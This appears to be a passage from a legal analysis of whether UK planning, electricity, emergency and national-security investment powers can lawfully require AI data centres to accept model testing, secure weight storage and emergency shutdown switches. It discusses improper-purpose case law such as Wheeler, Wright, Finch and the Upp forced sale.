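The result of the same-decision test depends on how strong a case the minister needs before he acts, as well as on the percentages. Suppose he scores the case for a condition requiring the switch out of 100, with supply contributing 70 points and AI safety 30. If he needs 60 points to impose the condition, he would have imposed it for supply alone. If he needs 80, he would not have imposed it without AI safety.

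No minister keeps such a score. Lord Sumption quoted an Australian judge's warning that a search for motives can become an "almost infinite analysis of the fears and desires" behind a decision. In practice, the court would look for evidence of what the minister would have done. His case would be stronger if the network engineers had asked for the switch before anyone mentioned AI, or if he had imposed the same switch on the smelter, and weaker if the engineers had been content with a gradual reduction in demand.

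He also has to raise the point in time. In *Eclairs*, the trial judge thought it "virtually inevitable" that the directors would have made the same decision for proper reasons. But they had not argued this or given evidence about it, so the judge refused to let the company rely on it, and the company eventually lost.

The condition might also contain parts the grid does not need, such as a duty to send the results of shutdown drills to the AI Security Institute. Lord James's reasoning is useful here, although he was in the minority. If the AI purpose added only that duty, a court may be able to strike out the duty and leave the switch in place.

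A government has a better argument if the minister merely welcomed the benefit to AI safety. Lord Bingham said in the Westminster homes case that councillors may hope that a proper use of their powers will win them votes. Lord Sumption likewise thought that a director may enthusiastically welcome a side benefit without making it his purpose. A minister who wants a switch for the grid's sake is allowed to be pleased that it would also stop a dangerous model. The distinction is real, but companies would understandably be suspicious of it.

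### Pressure over lawful conduct

A government may want to use the consent mainly to pressure a company into doing something the law does not otherwise require. English courts have been fairly hostile to this.

In 1975 the price of a colour television licence was about to rise from £12 to £18, and some people bought a new licence early to save money. The Home Office told them to pay the other £6 or lose the licence. The statute placed no express limit on the department's power to revoke licences, but in *Congreve v Secretary of State for the Home Office* the Court of Appeal held that the home secretary could not use that power to raise money Parliament had not authorised him to demand. When a peer asked whether the people responsible would pay the legal costs themselves, a Home Office minister replied that public funds would cover them (Hansard, 1975).

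In 1984 three players from the Leicester rugby club joined an England tour of apartheid South Africa. The city council, which supported a boycott, wanted the club to condemn the tour and urge the players not to go. When the club's response did not satisfy the council, it banned the club from a council recreation ground. The council relied on its statutory duty to promote good race relations in a city where about a quarter of the people were of Asian or Afro-Caribbean origin, but it lost in the House of Lords. The note on *Wheeler v Leicester City Council; In re Wheeler and others* quotes the judges' reasons, which were that the club had done nothing wrong and that persuasion must not become "illegitimate pressure coupled with the threat of sanctions".

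Lewisham council in London relied on the same duty when it stopped buying Shell's products. According to *R v Lewisham LBC, ex parte Shell UK Ltd*, a student summary by PastPaperHero, Shell argued that the council really wanted to influence the company's business in South Africa, which broke no British law. The court accepted that a council could consider race relations in its own borough when choosing a supplier. But that aim was inseparable from the council's wish to change Shell's policy abroad, so the whole decision was unlawful.

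An AI developer that refuses to let outsiders test its models is in a similar position, because British law does not require it to agree. How far the leverage cases protect it probably depends on what the condition covers:

- The minister offers a grid connection only if the company submits all its models for testing, including those it trains in Texas. This is close to *Shell*. The connection gives him a hold over the company, and the testing has nothing to do with the site.
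- The minister requires tests only of models that the company trains at the new site. The condition now concerns the activity that the connection makes possible, and *Wheeler* is easier to distinguish. He still needs a statutory purpose wide enough to include the danger from those models.
- The minister threatens to disconnect an existing data centre unless its owner accepts testing. *Congreve* is a serious obstacle, even if the statute lets him disconnect large users for any reason he thinks fit.

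The leverage cases do not depend on whether the authority's cause was important, so it would not help the government much to argue that preventing a biological attack matters more than £6 or a rugby tour. Leicester's opposition to apartheid was also a serious cause. The government has a better argument that a safety condition protects people from the applicant's own project, whereas Leicester punished a club for its opinions and its players' travel plans. That argument works only if the enabling statute covers the kind of harm that the condition would prevent.

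The government also cannot defend such a decision by arguing that nobody has a right to the benefit. In the 2014 case that Weightmans describes, Blackpool council declined to renew the office lease of a solicitor who had brought many injury claims against it. The council had no duty to offer her a new lease, but the judge quashed the decision because the council had wanted to punish her for lawful work.

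Purely voluntary schemes are safer. Under the Data Centre Covenant, a company that dislikes the terms can stay in the ordinary queue for a connection. If the queue became so long that only signatories could realistically build, a court might see the offer as a threat.

### Purposes and considerations

Improper purpose and taking irrelevant considerations into account overlap so much as grounds of review that some judges have treated them as the same. A purpose is what the decision-maker wants to achieve, while a consideration is something they take into account when deciding. A minister who requires a company to install a switch to protect the grid, but makes the requirement stricter because the company's founder criticised him, has a proper purpose but has taken an irrelevant consideration into account.

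The stag-hunting case of *Fewings* shows how hard it can be to keep them apart. Somerset County Council owned 148 acres of common land in the Quantock Hills, which it held under a statute about "the benefit, improvement or development of their area". Staghounds had hunted there since 1917, according to *Case precedent*, a textbook summary. In August 1993 the council voted by 26 to 22 to ban deer hunting there, mainly because most of the councillors thought it cruel. Mr Justice Laws, who later decided *Halls*, ruled the ban unlawful. The Independent reported that bans on council land in 35 counties might be illegal too.

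The Court of Appeal upheld his decision by two to one. Casemine's *R v. Somerset CC Ex p. Fewings (Quantock Staghounds)*, a summary of the judgments, explains that the council had behaved like a private landowner, who can ban hunting simply because he dislikes it. The councillors had not asked whether a ban would benefit the area. Lord Justice Simon Brown dissented because he thought that "benefit" was broad enough to include ethical objections to hunting and that elected councillors could take them into account. The court left open whether the council could impose a similar ban if it did ask whether the ban would benefit the area.

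Simon Brown also divided considerations into those a decision-maker must take into account, those he must not, and those he may if he thinks it right. The last group matters a good deal for AI safety, because a court might hold that an electricity minister cannot use his power to make AI models safe, but that he may still give AI safety some weight when he chooses between two ways of protecting the grid.

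The High Court's decision in *The Staff Side of the Police Negotiating Board v Secretary of State* (2011), which led to the 2012 appeal, offers some support for this. Unions challenged a change in the price index used to increase public pensions. The statute required ministers to estimate the general rise in prices. The new index usually showed lower inflation and could reduce the value of benefits by up to 15 per cent on average. Officials admitted that the need to save money had prompted the change. Two of the three judges held that, once the minister was satisfied that each index fairly measured prices, he could choose the cheaper one. They added that he would have chosen it even without the savings, because he and the chancellor genuinely thought it the better measure. Mr Justice McCombe dissented and doubted that anyone could be sure of that. The Court of Appeal upheld the new index.

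By the same reasoning, if two shutdown systems would protect the grid equally well, the minister could probably choose the one that software cannot block. But if the engineers thought that system was worse for the grid, choosing it would put his AI policy ahead of the statutory purpose, and he could not rely on the pensions case.

### Going to court in England and Wales

A claimant needs the court's permission to bring a judicial review and must have a "sufficient interest" in the decision. The company subject to the condition clearly has one, and a competitor or local resident may too. The court let the World Development Movement challenge aid for the Pergau Dam even though the group had no money at stake. An AI-safety group could therefore probably challenge a decision it thought too lenient, but it would still have to show that the decision was unlawful.

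A claimant must normally file a claim promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds for it first arose. The limit is six weeks for most planning decisions and 28 days for many decisions under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which governs investment screening. Companies often negotiate with officials for weeks before calling their lawyers, so they can easily miss such a deadline.

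If the company wins, the court can make a quashing order, but it does not have to. The order normally takes effect from the date of the decision. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 also lets judges suspend the order, so that the decision stays in force for a while, or make it prospective, so that the decision loses effect only for the future. In deciding whether to do either, they must consider, among other things, the interests of people who relied on the decision and of those who would benefit from quashing it. The government had wanted judges to use these new options by default, but Parliament removed that presumption from the bill.

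Suppose ministers made regulations requiring a shutdown switch at every large data centre, and a court found that they had used an electricity power for an improper purpose. An ordinary quashing order would let operators remove their switches the next day. The judge might suspend the order for six months to give Parliament time to pass a proper act. A prospective order would help the government more, because it would leave past fines and inspections valid. The company that brought the case would object that the ruling did not return its money.

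Since 2015 the court has also had to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one. This resembles the same-decision test but is easier for the government to satisfy, because the judges in the pensions case wanted something closer to certainty. A minister with mixed reasons still has a good chance of keeping the switch if he can produce a report in which network engineers recommended it before the AI officials became involved. A report that the engineers wrote after the company threatened to sue would be much less convincing.

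## UK planning and electricity powers

In England, a company that wants to build a data centre normally applies to the local council under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. According to *Data centres AI growth zones in planning*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the government's technology department wants AI data centres treated "like any other development". The council may refuse permission or grant it on "such conditions as they think fit". It must have regard to its development plan and to "any other material considerations", the act's term for relevant considerations. The act does not define these considerations or state a general purpose, so judges have had to work out both.

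### What planners may weigh

The courts require planning decisions to be based on considerations related to land use. A company needs permission for "development", which the act defines as building and similar operations on land, or a material change in its use. In *Stringer v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the High Court accepted that any consideration relating to the use and development of land could be relevant to a planning decision. It held that the minister had properly refused permission for houses near the Jodrell Bank radio telescope in Cheshire because they would interfere with its work, so planners can consider a development's effects beyond its own site.

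However, planning powers must be used for a planning purpose, which Lord Scarman described in a 1980s House of Lords case as one that "relates to the character of the use of land". A council deciding on a car factory may consider noise and lorries, but not whether the cars will have good brakes. An AI model is similarly the product of a data centre, so a council deciding on the data centre probably could not consider whether the model is safe.

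The leading modern case is *R (Wright) v Forest of Dean District Council*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2019. A company wanted to build a single wind turbine on farmland in Gloucestershire. It promised that a community benefit society, a kind of cooperative, would run the turbine and give 4 per cent of the turnover each year to a local fund. The council counted the donation in the scheme's favour and made it a condition of planning permission. Peter Wright, a local resident, challenged the permission and won in all three courts.

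Lord Sales, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that the donation was not a material consideration. It would not change how anyone used the land, and it did not deal with any effect of the turbine. The company had offered it to make the application more attractive, and a planning authority may not sell permissions. (If it could, a bad scheme with a generous developer would beat a good scheme with a mean one.)

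The council's case had some merit. The money would have come from the turbine's earnings and gone to people living near it, and government policy encouraged community energy schemes. The developer asked the court to adopt a more modern and generous idea of planning, but Lord Sales replied in effect that the meaning was settled and that Parliament could change it. A few months later he dissented in the pensions case in favour of the broader purpose, so he did not always read powers narrowly.

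An AI company might similarly offer to let the AI Security Institute test every model it makes if a council approves its site. The public would gain far more from this than from a village fund, but in law the two offers look alike. *Wright* is also a problem for a condition limited to models trained at the site, because the donation in that case came from the turbine's income, which the site also produced. The government would also have to argue that testing guards against a harm caused by the use of the land, which was not true of the donation.

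### The three requirements as planning conditions

The power to impose "such conditions as they think fit" is limited. Under *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980), a condition must serve a planning purpose and no ulterior one, relate fairly and reasonably to the development, and not be irrational. National policy adds that conditions should be necessary, precise and enforceable.

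Requirement (a), notice and testing of large training runs, is the hardest to fit within these powers. The best argument for it comes from *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held by three to two that a council considering an oil well had to assess the emissions from burning the oil, even though it would be burned elsewhere. By analogy, planners deciding on a data centre could perhaps consider what happens to the models trained there.

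I do not think the argument gets very far... no council's lawyer would rest a case on it alone.

In *Finch*, Lord Leggatt, for the majority, relied on the fact that all the oil would inevitably be burned. He contrasted oil with products such as steel, whose eventual use nobody can predict when the factory is built. An AI model is closer to steel, because the harm depends on what the model turns out to be able to do and how people use it. *Finch* also concerned the information a council must have before it decides, not the conditions it may impose. A condition requiring testing would very probably fail.

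Requirement (b), secure storage of model weights, covers both physical and digital security. Fences, guarded entrances and the layout of buildings are ordinary planning matters. National planning policy already directs councils to consider malicious threats and wider security needs, and neighbours have a fair interest in not living beside an easy target for saboteurs. Encryption and limits on outgoing data are harder to justify as planning matters, because stealing weights over the internet doesn't affect the land. The government could reply that a secure data centre is a different kind of land use from an insecure one, much as a prison differs from a hostel. But a prison's security protects the people around it, whereas encrypting weights protects people wherever they live.

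The council would also have to define "secure" in the condition, and the standards are still developing. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a joint research programme between the technology department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre on new ways to protect model weights. Planners usually leave technical matters to a specialist regulator where one exists, and the government has proposed a separate regime for data centres, with its own thresholds for reporting security incidents. Once that regime is in force, a council will find it harder to justify its own cyber-security condition.

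Requirement (c), the emergency shutdown, has a respectable planning justification. A large data centre contains batteries, fuel tanks and high-voltage equipment, and firefighters need a way to cut the power before they go in. A council could require a switch for that reason, and probably a plan for using it. The company would argue that a fire switch need not resist interference by the company's own software, and that regular drills against a runaway model have nothing to do with fire. The requirement for a plain switch would probably survive a legal challenge, but the AI-specific features would be at risk.

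A company can also make promises in a planning agreement under section 106 of the 1990 act, but this does not avoid the limits set in *Wright*. Under regulations made in 2010, an authority may treat a promise as a reason for granting permission only if the promise is necessary to make the development acceptable in planning terms and is directly related to the development.

### The ministerial route

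The Planning Act 2008 created a separate system in which ministers decide whether to approve nationally significant infrastructure projects, such as power stations. Section 35 lets the secretary of state direct certain other projects into that system, and regulations extended this power to data centres in early 2026. The developer then needs a development consent order from the minister instead of planning permission from the council.

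The minister can take over an application this way only if the developer makes a qualifying request and the project is of national significance and meets the section's other requirements, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations Debate* (2025). The regulations set no minimum size, according to Forsters' *Data centres formally brought into the NSIP regime*, so the minister must judge whether a project is nationally significant. CMS, another law firm, thought this left developers with significant uncertainty. In Parallel Parliament's *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a minister repeated a phrase from a 2013 policy statement, promising that ministers would consider "all relevant matters" in the meantime.

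Companies have started to use the route. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, New Barn Road, Dartford* (2026) records a direction for a site in Kent, and its *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026) records one dated 2 December for a campus near King's Lynn. Ministers are also gaining a power to do the opposite and take individual projects out of the national system, as Browne Jacobson's *Data centres and on site energy generation* explains.

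A section 35 direction depends on whether a project is of national significance, and a data centre is no less significant if its owner refuses to have its models tested. A minister would therefore struggle to justify giving directions only to companies that accept AI-safety requirements. The minister would not have much to gain either, because a company that disliked the terms could apply to the council instead. Clark and colleagues note that councils in England must already give substantial weight to the national need for data centres.

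### Could a policy statement bring AI safety in?

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published its *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) on 28 October 2026. The statement applies to England and will guide technical assessments, examinations by planning inspectors and the minister's final decisions. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027. A Commons committee is examining the draft. Its questions, published in UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026), refer to a proposed threshold of 100 MW, which the hypothetical 300 MW site would exceed. The committee also asks whether the draft deals properly with "security and resilience risks", but none of its questions is about what models trained in the data centres might do.

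Suppose ministers added a chapter on AI safety. They would have several arguments for its being lawful:

- The 2008 act lets a policy statement describe action to mitigate the impact of a type of development, and dangerous models are arguably an impact of AI data centres.
- Once a statement is in force, the minister must generally follow it. He must also have regard to other matters that he thinks "both important and relevant", which sounds more generous than the 1990 act.
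- Energy policy statements already deal with national security, and expect developers to design protective measures into new infrastructure.
- Parliament scrutinises a policy statement before ministers adopt it.

A policy statement, however, is still ministers' policy. In *Aberdeen City and Shire Strategic Development Planning Authority v Elsick Development Company* (2017), planners wanted house-builders to pay into a fund for roads that some of their developments would barely affect. The Supreme Court held that putting the demand in the development plan did not make an irrelevant matter relevant. The case was Scottish and concerned a local plan, but the reasoning seems to apply to a national one too, because otherwise ministers could enlarge their own powers by writing a document. Parliamentary scrutiny does not solve this, because a committee hearing and a vote on a policy do not amend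 the act. The act also lets the minister impose requirements only "in connection with the development", so they must still relate to the development of land.

A policy statement could therefore considerably strengthen the legal case for requirement (b), at least for the physical and cyber security of the site, and help somewhat with (c). It could set out how much weight the minister should give these matters and require developers to address them from the start. It probably could not make (a) lawful. Anyone who wants to challenge a policy statement must do so within six weeks of its publication or adoption. If nobody did, a company that applied two years later would have to challenge the requirement in its own consent order, and the government could rely on a policy that no court had questioned.

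### The purposes of electricity law

Consent to build is of little use without an electricity supply. In Great Britain, the publicly owned National Energy System Operator (NESO) plans the electricity system and manages the queue for connections to the high-voltage network. Network companies own the wires, and the regulator, Ofgem, supervises these companies under licences. A minister sets policy and has some direct powers.

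The Electricity Act 1989 is more helpful than the planning acts because it states its purposes. The principal objective of both the minister and the regulator is "to protect the interests of existing and future consumers" of electricity. Under the act, these interests include security of supply and action on climate change. Both must also consider the need to meet all reasonable demands for electricity, and both must protect the public from dangers from its generation, transmission, distribution or supply. The Energy Act 2023 gives NESO its own objectives of net zero, security of supply, and efficiency and economy.

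The act protects people's interests as consumers of electricity. A lawyer for the government would notice this wording first, because everybody uses electricity and has an interest in not dying in a pandemic that an AI model helped to cause. However, people don't have that interest as consumers of electricity, and if the act protected all their interests, the regulator could use its powers for purposes as unrelated to electricity as banning cigarettes.

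Section 29 is more promising because it lets the minister make safety regulations to protect the public from dangers arising from the supply of electricity or "from the use of electricity supplied". Training a model is a use of electricity, and the section does not limit the danger to electric shock. Lord Nicholls's approach in *Spath Holme* would also help, because under it Parliament need not have foreseen AI in 1989 if the Act's words cover the problem.

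The rest of the section weakens the government's reading. It mentions the use of electricity alongside electric lines and plant, and then refers to personal injury and damage to property, which suggests dangers such as shocks, fires and explosions. The government's reading would also let an energy minister regulate lending, surgery and journalism, because banks, hospitals and newspapers all run on electricity. A court would almost certainly not go that far, and it is hard to find a limit that includes AI models but excludes newspapers. The most likely limit is physical danger from the equipment itself, which would cover a shutdown switch for overheating machines but not a test for biological-weapons skills.

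So requirement (a) again fails, except for the notice of demand swings that network engineers need. Requirement (b) mostly fails too. The systems that control the site's power should be protected for electrical reasons, because an intruder who could switch 300 MW on and off would endanger the grid, but those reasons need not extend to the weights, which can be stored on a separate system.

Requirement (c) has the strongest case, because a rule about how and when a site disconnects plainly concerns security of supply. The network's technical rules already cover cutting demand in an emergency, including demand from large customers connected directly to the high-voltage system. Engineers also worry about data centres that disconnect by themselves. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in Virginia dropped off the grid almost at once after a power line fault.

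Disconnecting a data centre from the grid does not necessarily stop it, because sites have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid fails. In *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026), an Irish politician makes a similar point about proposed contracts that would let suppliers interrupt data centres' gas, saying that the centres would probably switch to burning diesel. A minister worried about a dangerous model would have to stop the generators as well. Grid management only requires the site to stop drawing power, so a condition that also covered the generators would raise questions about its real purpose.

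### Emergency and security directions

Ministers also have stronger powers for emergencies. Section 96 of the Electricity Act lets the minister direct electricity companies to do particular things to preserve "the security of buildings or installations" used for electricity, or to mitigate a civil emergency. The Act defines a civil emergency as one that, in the minister's opinion, is or may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies. An AI system's attack on the grid would meet this definition, but an AI system helping someone make a pathogen would not.

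The section also applies to companies that generate, transmit, distribute or supply electricity, while an ordinary data centre only consumes it. A site with its own gas turbines might be covered as a generator, which would give the minister direct power over the turbines, but the minister could still use that power only for one of the two purposes.

Under the Energy Act 1976, ministers can obtain temporary powers to regulate or prohibit consumers' use of electricity during an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies. They could then order a data centre to stop, but only in an energy emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers a wider range of emergencies, including events that threaten serious damage to human welfare. A court would probably accept that a model causing mass harm met that test. The Act allows temporary regulations, subject to Parliament's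 approval, once an emergency has occurred or is about to occur. It could not be used to impose a permanent duty to install switches or run drills at every new site.

### The Data Centre Covenant

The government's most ambitious use of grid connections so far is a bargain. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the Budget on 28 October, estimates that Britain will need 6,000 MW of AI data-centre capacity by 2030. It argues that the country cannot leave the computing behind the health service and defence almost entirely overseas. The document then sets out tests that all data centres are "encouraged to meet" and that "strategic" ones must meet to receive extra help:

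1. *Electricity bills.* Data centres should pay the energy costs they create, make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request, and support security of supply and clean power.
2. *Local communities.* Strategic sites should agree a Local Benefit Plan, a substantial investment in things like transport, parks and town centres, in proportion to the size of the development.
3. *The environment.* New sites should use at most 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, limit their use of public water and reuse waste heat where there is a local customer. Strategic sites should report every year on their energy and water use.
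4. *Jobs and industry.* Developers should create local jobs and apprenticeships, prefer British suppliers and contribute to the development of British AI hardware.
5. *Security.* According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a blog's summary, data centres should provide secure and reliable computing for public services, work with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, share relevant information with the government and join exercises on prioritising essential services.

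The fifth test is about keeping services running and intruders out. It overlaps with requirement (b), and a government could stretch "relevant information" to include notice of large training runs. It does not require anyone to test a model or be able to stop one.

In return, a Ministerial Control Centre under the AI minister will help sites that show enough strategic value. Bot Mutiny lists four kinds of help. The government will reserve and reallocate grid connections, including capacity that other projects give up. It will work with NESO and the network companies to find places that could have capacity before 2030, and it will help strategic sites take over existing contracts for pre-2030 connections. "Exceptionally strategic" projects may also generate their own power on site while they wait, under tight controls. The government has not yet defined "strategic", and Law360's *UK Data Centre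 Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reports that lawyers are concerned that uncertainty about the conditions will complicate investment.

The covenant grants no legal powers, so each kind of help needs a separate legal basis. Ministers can generally give advice or introduce a developer to a network company without a statute. On-site power stations need their own consents, and a gas plant above 50 MW in England generally needs consent under the Planning Act 2008. The most valuable benefit, a reserved or reallocated grid connection, depends on the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025. That act lets the minister and Ofgem change licences, industry rules and individual connection agreements to improve how the industry manages connections. It also allows the connection queue to follow strategic energy plans instead of application dates.

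The queue needed reform. Foot Anstey's *How the Demand Connections' reform will impact data centre development* reports that applications to connect to the high-voltage network grew by 460 per cent between December 2024 and June 2025. In the 2025 Budget, the government promised to remove speculative projects from the queue so that only "the most strategic and credible" went ahead, according to PublicTechnology's *Budget 2025 DSIT to deliver datacentre plan* (2025). Mondaq's *AI growth zones in the UK to promote AI data centre investment* reports that, under the reformed process, a project must be both "ready" and "needed" to get a firm offer, and that the operator can reserve capacity at a particular connection point for strategic projects. Burges Salmon reports that the energy department is working out how to identify and prioritise strategic demand.

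### A voluntary bargain over a scarce connection

The government calls its side of the covenant "a clear offer" (quoted in Woollacott, 2026, *Data Centre Covenant*), and nobody has to accept it. Bot Mutiny found no penalty in the text for failing a test, and a campaigner quoted by Alexander calls the scheme toothless. This might suggest that a voluntary scheme cannot be unlawful, or at least that nobody would bother to sue.

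The likely claimant is a company that lost its place because NESO reserved the capacity for another site. A company that signed up and received its connection would have little reason to complain, but the company that lost its place agreed to nothing. It could argue that the minister, Ofgem or NESO had used a statutory power over connections to reward conduct unrelated to connections. The fact that the other company signed up voluntarily would not answer that argument.

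The covenant already has this problem. The first test and much of the third fit easily within electricity law, but it is much less obvious why an electricity power should favour a developer that pays for a park or buys British chips. The park is worryingly similar to the community fund in *Wright*, although that case was about planning and a court might read the 2025 act more generously.

The government's best reply is that Parliament deliberately gave up first come, first served, so somebody now has to decide which projects matter most to the country, and a site that will serve hospitals and resist sabotage matters more than one that will not. Ofgem must also consider economic growth when it regulates. On this view, "strategic" calls for a broad judgment of a kind that courts are reluctant to second-guess. The displaced company would reply that Parliament had in mind plans for the energy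 system, and that the word "strategic" in a Treasury paper cannot widen a statutory power. The company's argument has some force, but a court would probably allow at least the security test, because continuity of public services is a sensible reason to consider who gets scarce electricity.

If ministers added AI-safety requirements to the covenant, the shutdown switch would be the easiest to defend in court, since it helps the grid if engineers design it with the grid in mind. Secure storage of model weights could come under the fifth test, on the argument that a site holding sensitive public data and valuable models has strategic value only if it is secure. That argument is stronger than any available under section 29. Model testing would be the most open to challenge, because the 2025 act is about managing a queue. The government could argue that it should not allocate national grid capacity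 to projects that might endanger the nation, and many people would find that persuasive, but the same reasoning would justify refusing a connection to any business the government distrusted.

A decision can also be unlawful because the wrong person made it. In *H Lavender & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel because the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had let the agriculture minister decide for him. The law treats all secretaries of state as holding one office, so cooperation between departments is usually safe, but Ofgem and NESO are separate bodies with their own duties. If the AI minister's control centre sent NESO a list of approved sites and NESO moved them up the queue without making its own assessment, a displaced rival could challenge the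 decision without proving an improper purpose.

Ministers could reduce the legal risk by offering different rewards for different commitments. They could reward a company for accepting model testing with benefits that do not affect other applicants' places in the queue, such as advice, access to the AI Security Institute's experts or a government contract. They could offer a grid connection only in return for commitments that NESO would have reason to want anyway. But companies want the connection most, so this would leave the government with less to bargain with.

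## UK investment screening and the breadth of national security

Planning and electricity law give the government little control over what an AI model can do. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 looks more promising because a minister who fears that a hostile state will steal a model's weights can give that as the reason for intervening, without linking it to land or the grid. But the act applies only to acquisitions, and it covers only risks to national security, a term that Parliament chose not to define.

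### From acquisition to final order

The process starts with a "trigger event" under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, which occurs when a buyer, British or foreign, gains control of an entity, such as a company, or of an asset. Control of a company usually means that the buyer's shares or votes rise above 25 or 50 per cent, or reach 75 per cent. A smaller stake is enough if it lets the buyer materially influence the company's policy. Assets include land, movable property and commercially valuable information, and the act gives source code, algorithms and software as examples.

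Buyers making certain investments in 17 critical sectors must notify the government and wait for clearance, according to the law firm HFW's briefing *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. Other buyers may notify voluntarily, and many do so for peace of mind.

In the second step, the minister may call in an acquisition for review if he "reasonably suspects" that it has given rise, or may give rise, to a risk to national security. He can call in each acquisition only once. If the deal has already gone through, he must do so within six months of learning of it, and normally within five years of the deal itself.

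The assessment that follows lasts 30 working days, and the minister can extend it by another 45. The Investment Security Unit, a team of civil servants, consults other departments and the security agencies, compares possible remedies and summarises what the companies have said. Meanwhile, the minister can demand information and make an interim order to stop the parties from pre-empting his decision.

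He must then either clear the acquisition or make a final order. Section 26 sets two conditions for an order:

- The minister must be "satisfied, on the balance of probabilities" that there is or will be a trigger event and that a risk to national security has arisen or would arise from it.
- He must reasonably consider the order's terms "necessary and proportionate for the purpose of preventing, remedying or mitigating the risk".

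The first condition is less demanding than it may sound, because the minister needs to think only that a risk probably exists, not that the harm will probably happen. The second condition makes the statutory purpose part of the power itself. A planning authority can at least rely on the words "such conditions as they think fit", but a minister who adds a term to a final order for another purpose has no similarly broad wording to rely on.

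A final order can block an acquisition, unwind it or attach conditions to it, according to the government's list, *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021*. The conditions can require people "to do, or not to do, particular things", and breaching them is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. HFW counted 25 final orders in roughly the first two and a half years of the regime.

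### Why Parliament left the term undefined

When MPs examined the bill in December 2020, the opposition proposed a list of factors that ministers might consider, including supply chains, critical infrastructure, human rights and climate risk (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 1*, 2020). The minister, Nadhim Zahawi, opposed the list because threats change and because a list in the act might affect how people read other security laws. He also rejected a test based on industrial strategy, and promised that the powers "cannot and will not be used for economic, political or any other reasons". The committee rejected the list by nine votes to five.

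Supporters of the list wanted clarity for businesses, but some also worried that the power could be abused. Peter Grant, a Scottish National Party MP, recalled that British governments had once treated striking miners as a threat to national security. The Conservative Andrew Griffith opposed the list, warning that a court might use even an illustrative one to narrow the power.

The Lords had a similar argument the following March over a Labour amendment to add "public order and public safety". Baroness Hayter pointed out that Japan's screening law covered both. The minister, Lord Callanan, replied that the bill was about national security, "nothing more, nothing less", and that the amendment would expand it substantially (Hansard, *Grand Committee*, 2021). A danger to public safety would count only if it was also a risk to national security. Baroness Noakes, from his own party, was uneasy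 about this and said the government was handing the courts "a blank sheet of paper".

A company could quote these statements in court, but they might not help it much. Zahawi's promise was categorical, as Lord Bingham required in *Spath Holme*, but it mostly ruled out aims that the words "national security" already excluded. Nobody assured Parliament that the act would never apply to a runaway AI system. Callanan's refusal is more useful to the company because it shows that the government considered including public safety and decided against it.

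In *Rehman*, a 2001 deportation case, Lord Hoffmann treated the meaning of national security as a question of law and defined it as "the security of the United Kingdom and its people". He thought that whether something serves that security was a matter of judgment and policy, and so mainly for ministers. On this approach, a court would decide for itself whether a type of harm can count as a threat to national security, but would give the minister wide discretion to decide how serious the danger is.

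In a later debate, Lord Lansley feared that ministers would use final orders in place of export licences because Parliament scrutinised the orders less closely. The minister replied that he would be unlikely to be able to call in an acquisition if export controls already dealt with the risk (Hansard, 2021). But he also said that export controls could not, for example, direct how people use sensitive assets inside Britain. That example helps a government that wants to tell a data-centre operator how to guard its model weights.

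### The forced sale of Upp

The best-known litigation under the act concerns Upp, a British broadband company. LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, bought the company for £100 in January 2021, when it was dormant, and renamed it Upp. A senior official had told LetterOne that she "could not imagine" the minister calling in the deal. A year after the purchase, Upp's network reached eight towns in East Anglia.

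Russia then invaded Ukraine, and Britain imposed sanctions on four of LetterOne's founders. The minister called in the purchase in May 2022, which the act allowed because it covers deals made from 12 November 2020, the day after the government introduced the bill. In December the minister ordered LetterOne to sell all of Upp. Virgin Media O2 bought it in September 2023 for less than the £143.7 million LetterOne had invested.

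Officials feared that the Russian state could pressure the owners in order to obtain customers' data for espionage, disrupt the network or influence the company's strategy. They had compared a forced sale with a package of conditions. Under the conditions, LetterOne would have had little access to Upp's sites, data and staff, the government would have approved directors, and an independent auditor would have checked compliance twice a year. The National Cyber Security Centre advised that the package would not meaningfully reduce the risks.

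LetterOne asked the High Court to quash the order. It argued that the sale was a disproportionate interference with its property, that it deserved compensation, that the minister had considered the wrong factors and made too few inquiries, and that the decision was irrational and the procedure unfair. Mrs Justice Farbey (2024) rejected all these arguments and thought several too weak to deserve a full hearing.

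LetterOne accepted that its purchase had created a risk to national security and that some final order was justified. It argued that the minister should have imposed the conditions instead of ordering the sale. The case therefore shows how hard it is to challenge a remedy, but it does not test what national security means or whether a minister may use the act for another purpose.

### How much the court left to the minister

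Farbey started from the principle that Parliament has entrusted ministers with assessing security risks. Ministers can draw on expertise across government, and voters can remove them if they get it wrong. LetterOne objected that the Investment Security Unit knew nothing about broadband, but she thought it was enough that the unit had consulted people who did. She also held that the minister did not have to wait for signs of Russian pressure before acting.

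The judge decided for herself whether the procedure had been fair and whether the order struck a fair balance between security and property. On the second question, however, she gave so much weight to the minister's view that she thought her review differed little in practice from ordinary irrationality review.

LetterOne's closest argument to improper purpose was that the minister had taken irrelevant diplomatic considerations into account. The Foreign Office had advised that a sale carried less diplomatic risk than milder remedies, and another document recorded a concern that allies might think Britain "too soft". Farbey held that, on a fair reading, the papers did not show that the minister had acted for any reason other than national security. His officials had set out the statutory test, and he had marked the passage by hand. In the Pergau Dam case, the diplomatic motive made the aid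 unlawful because little else supported it, whereas here there was a security case that LetterOne did not deny.

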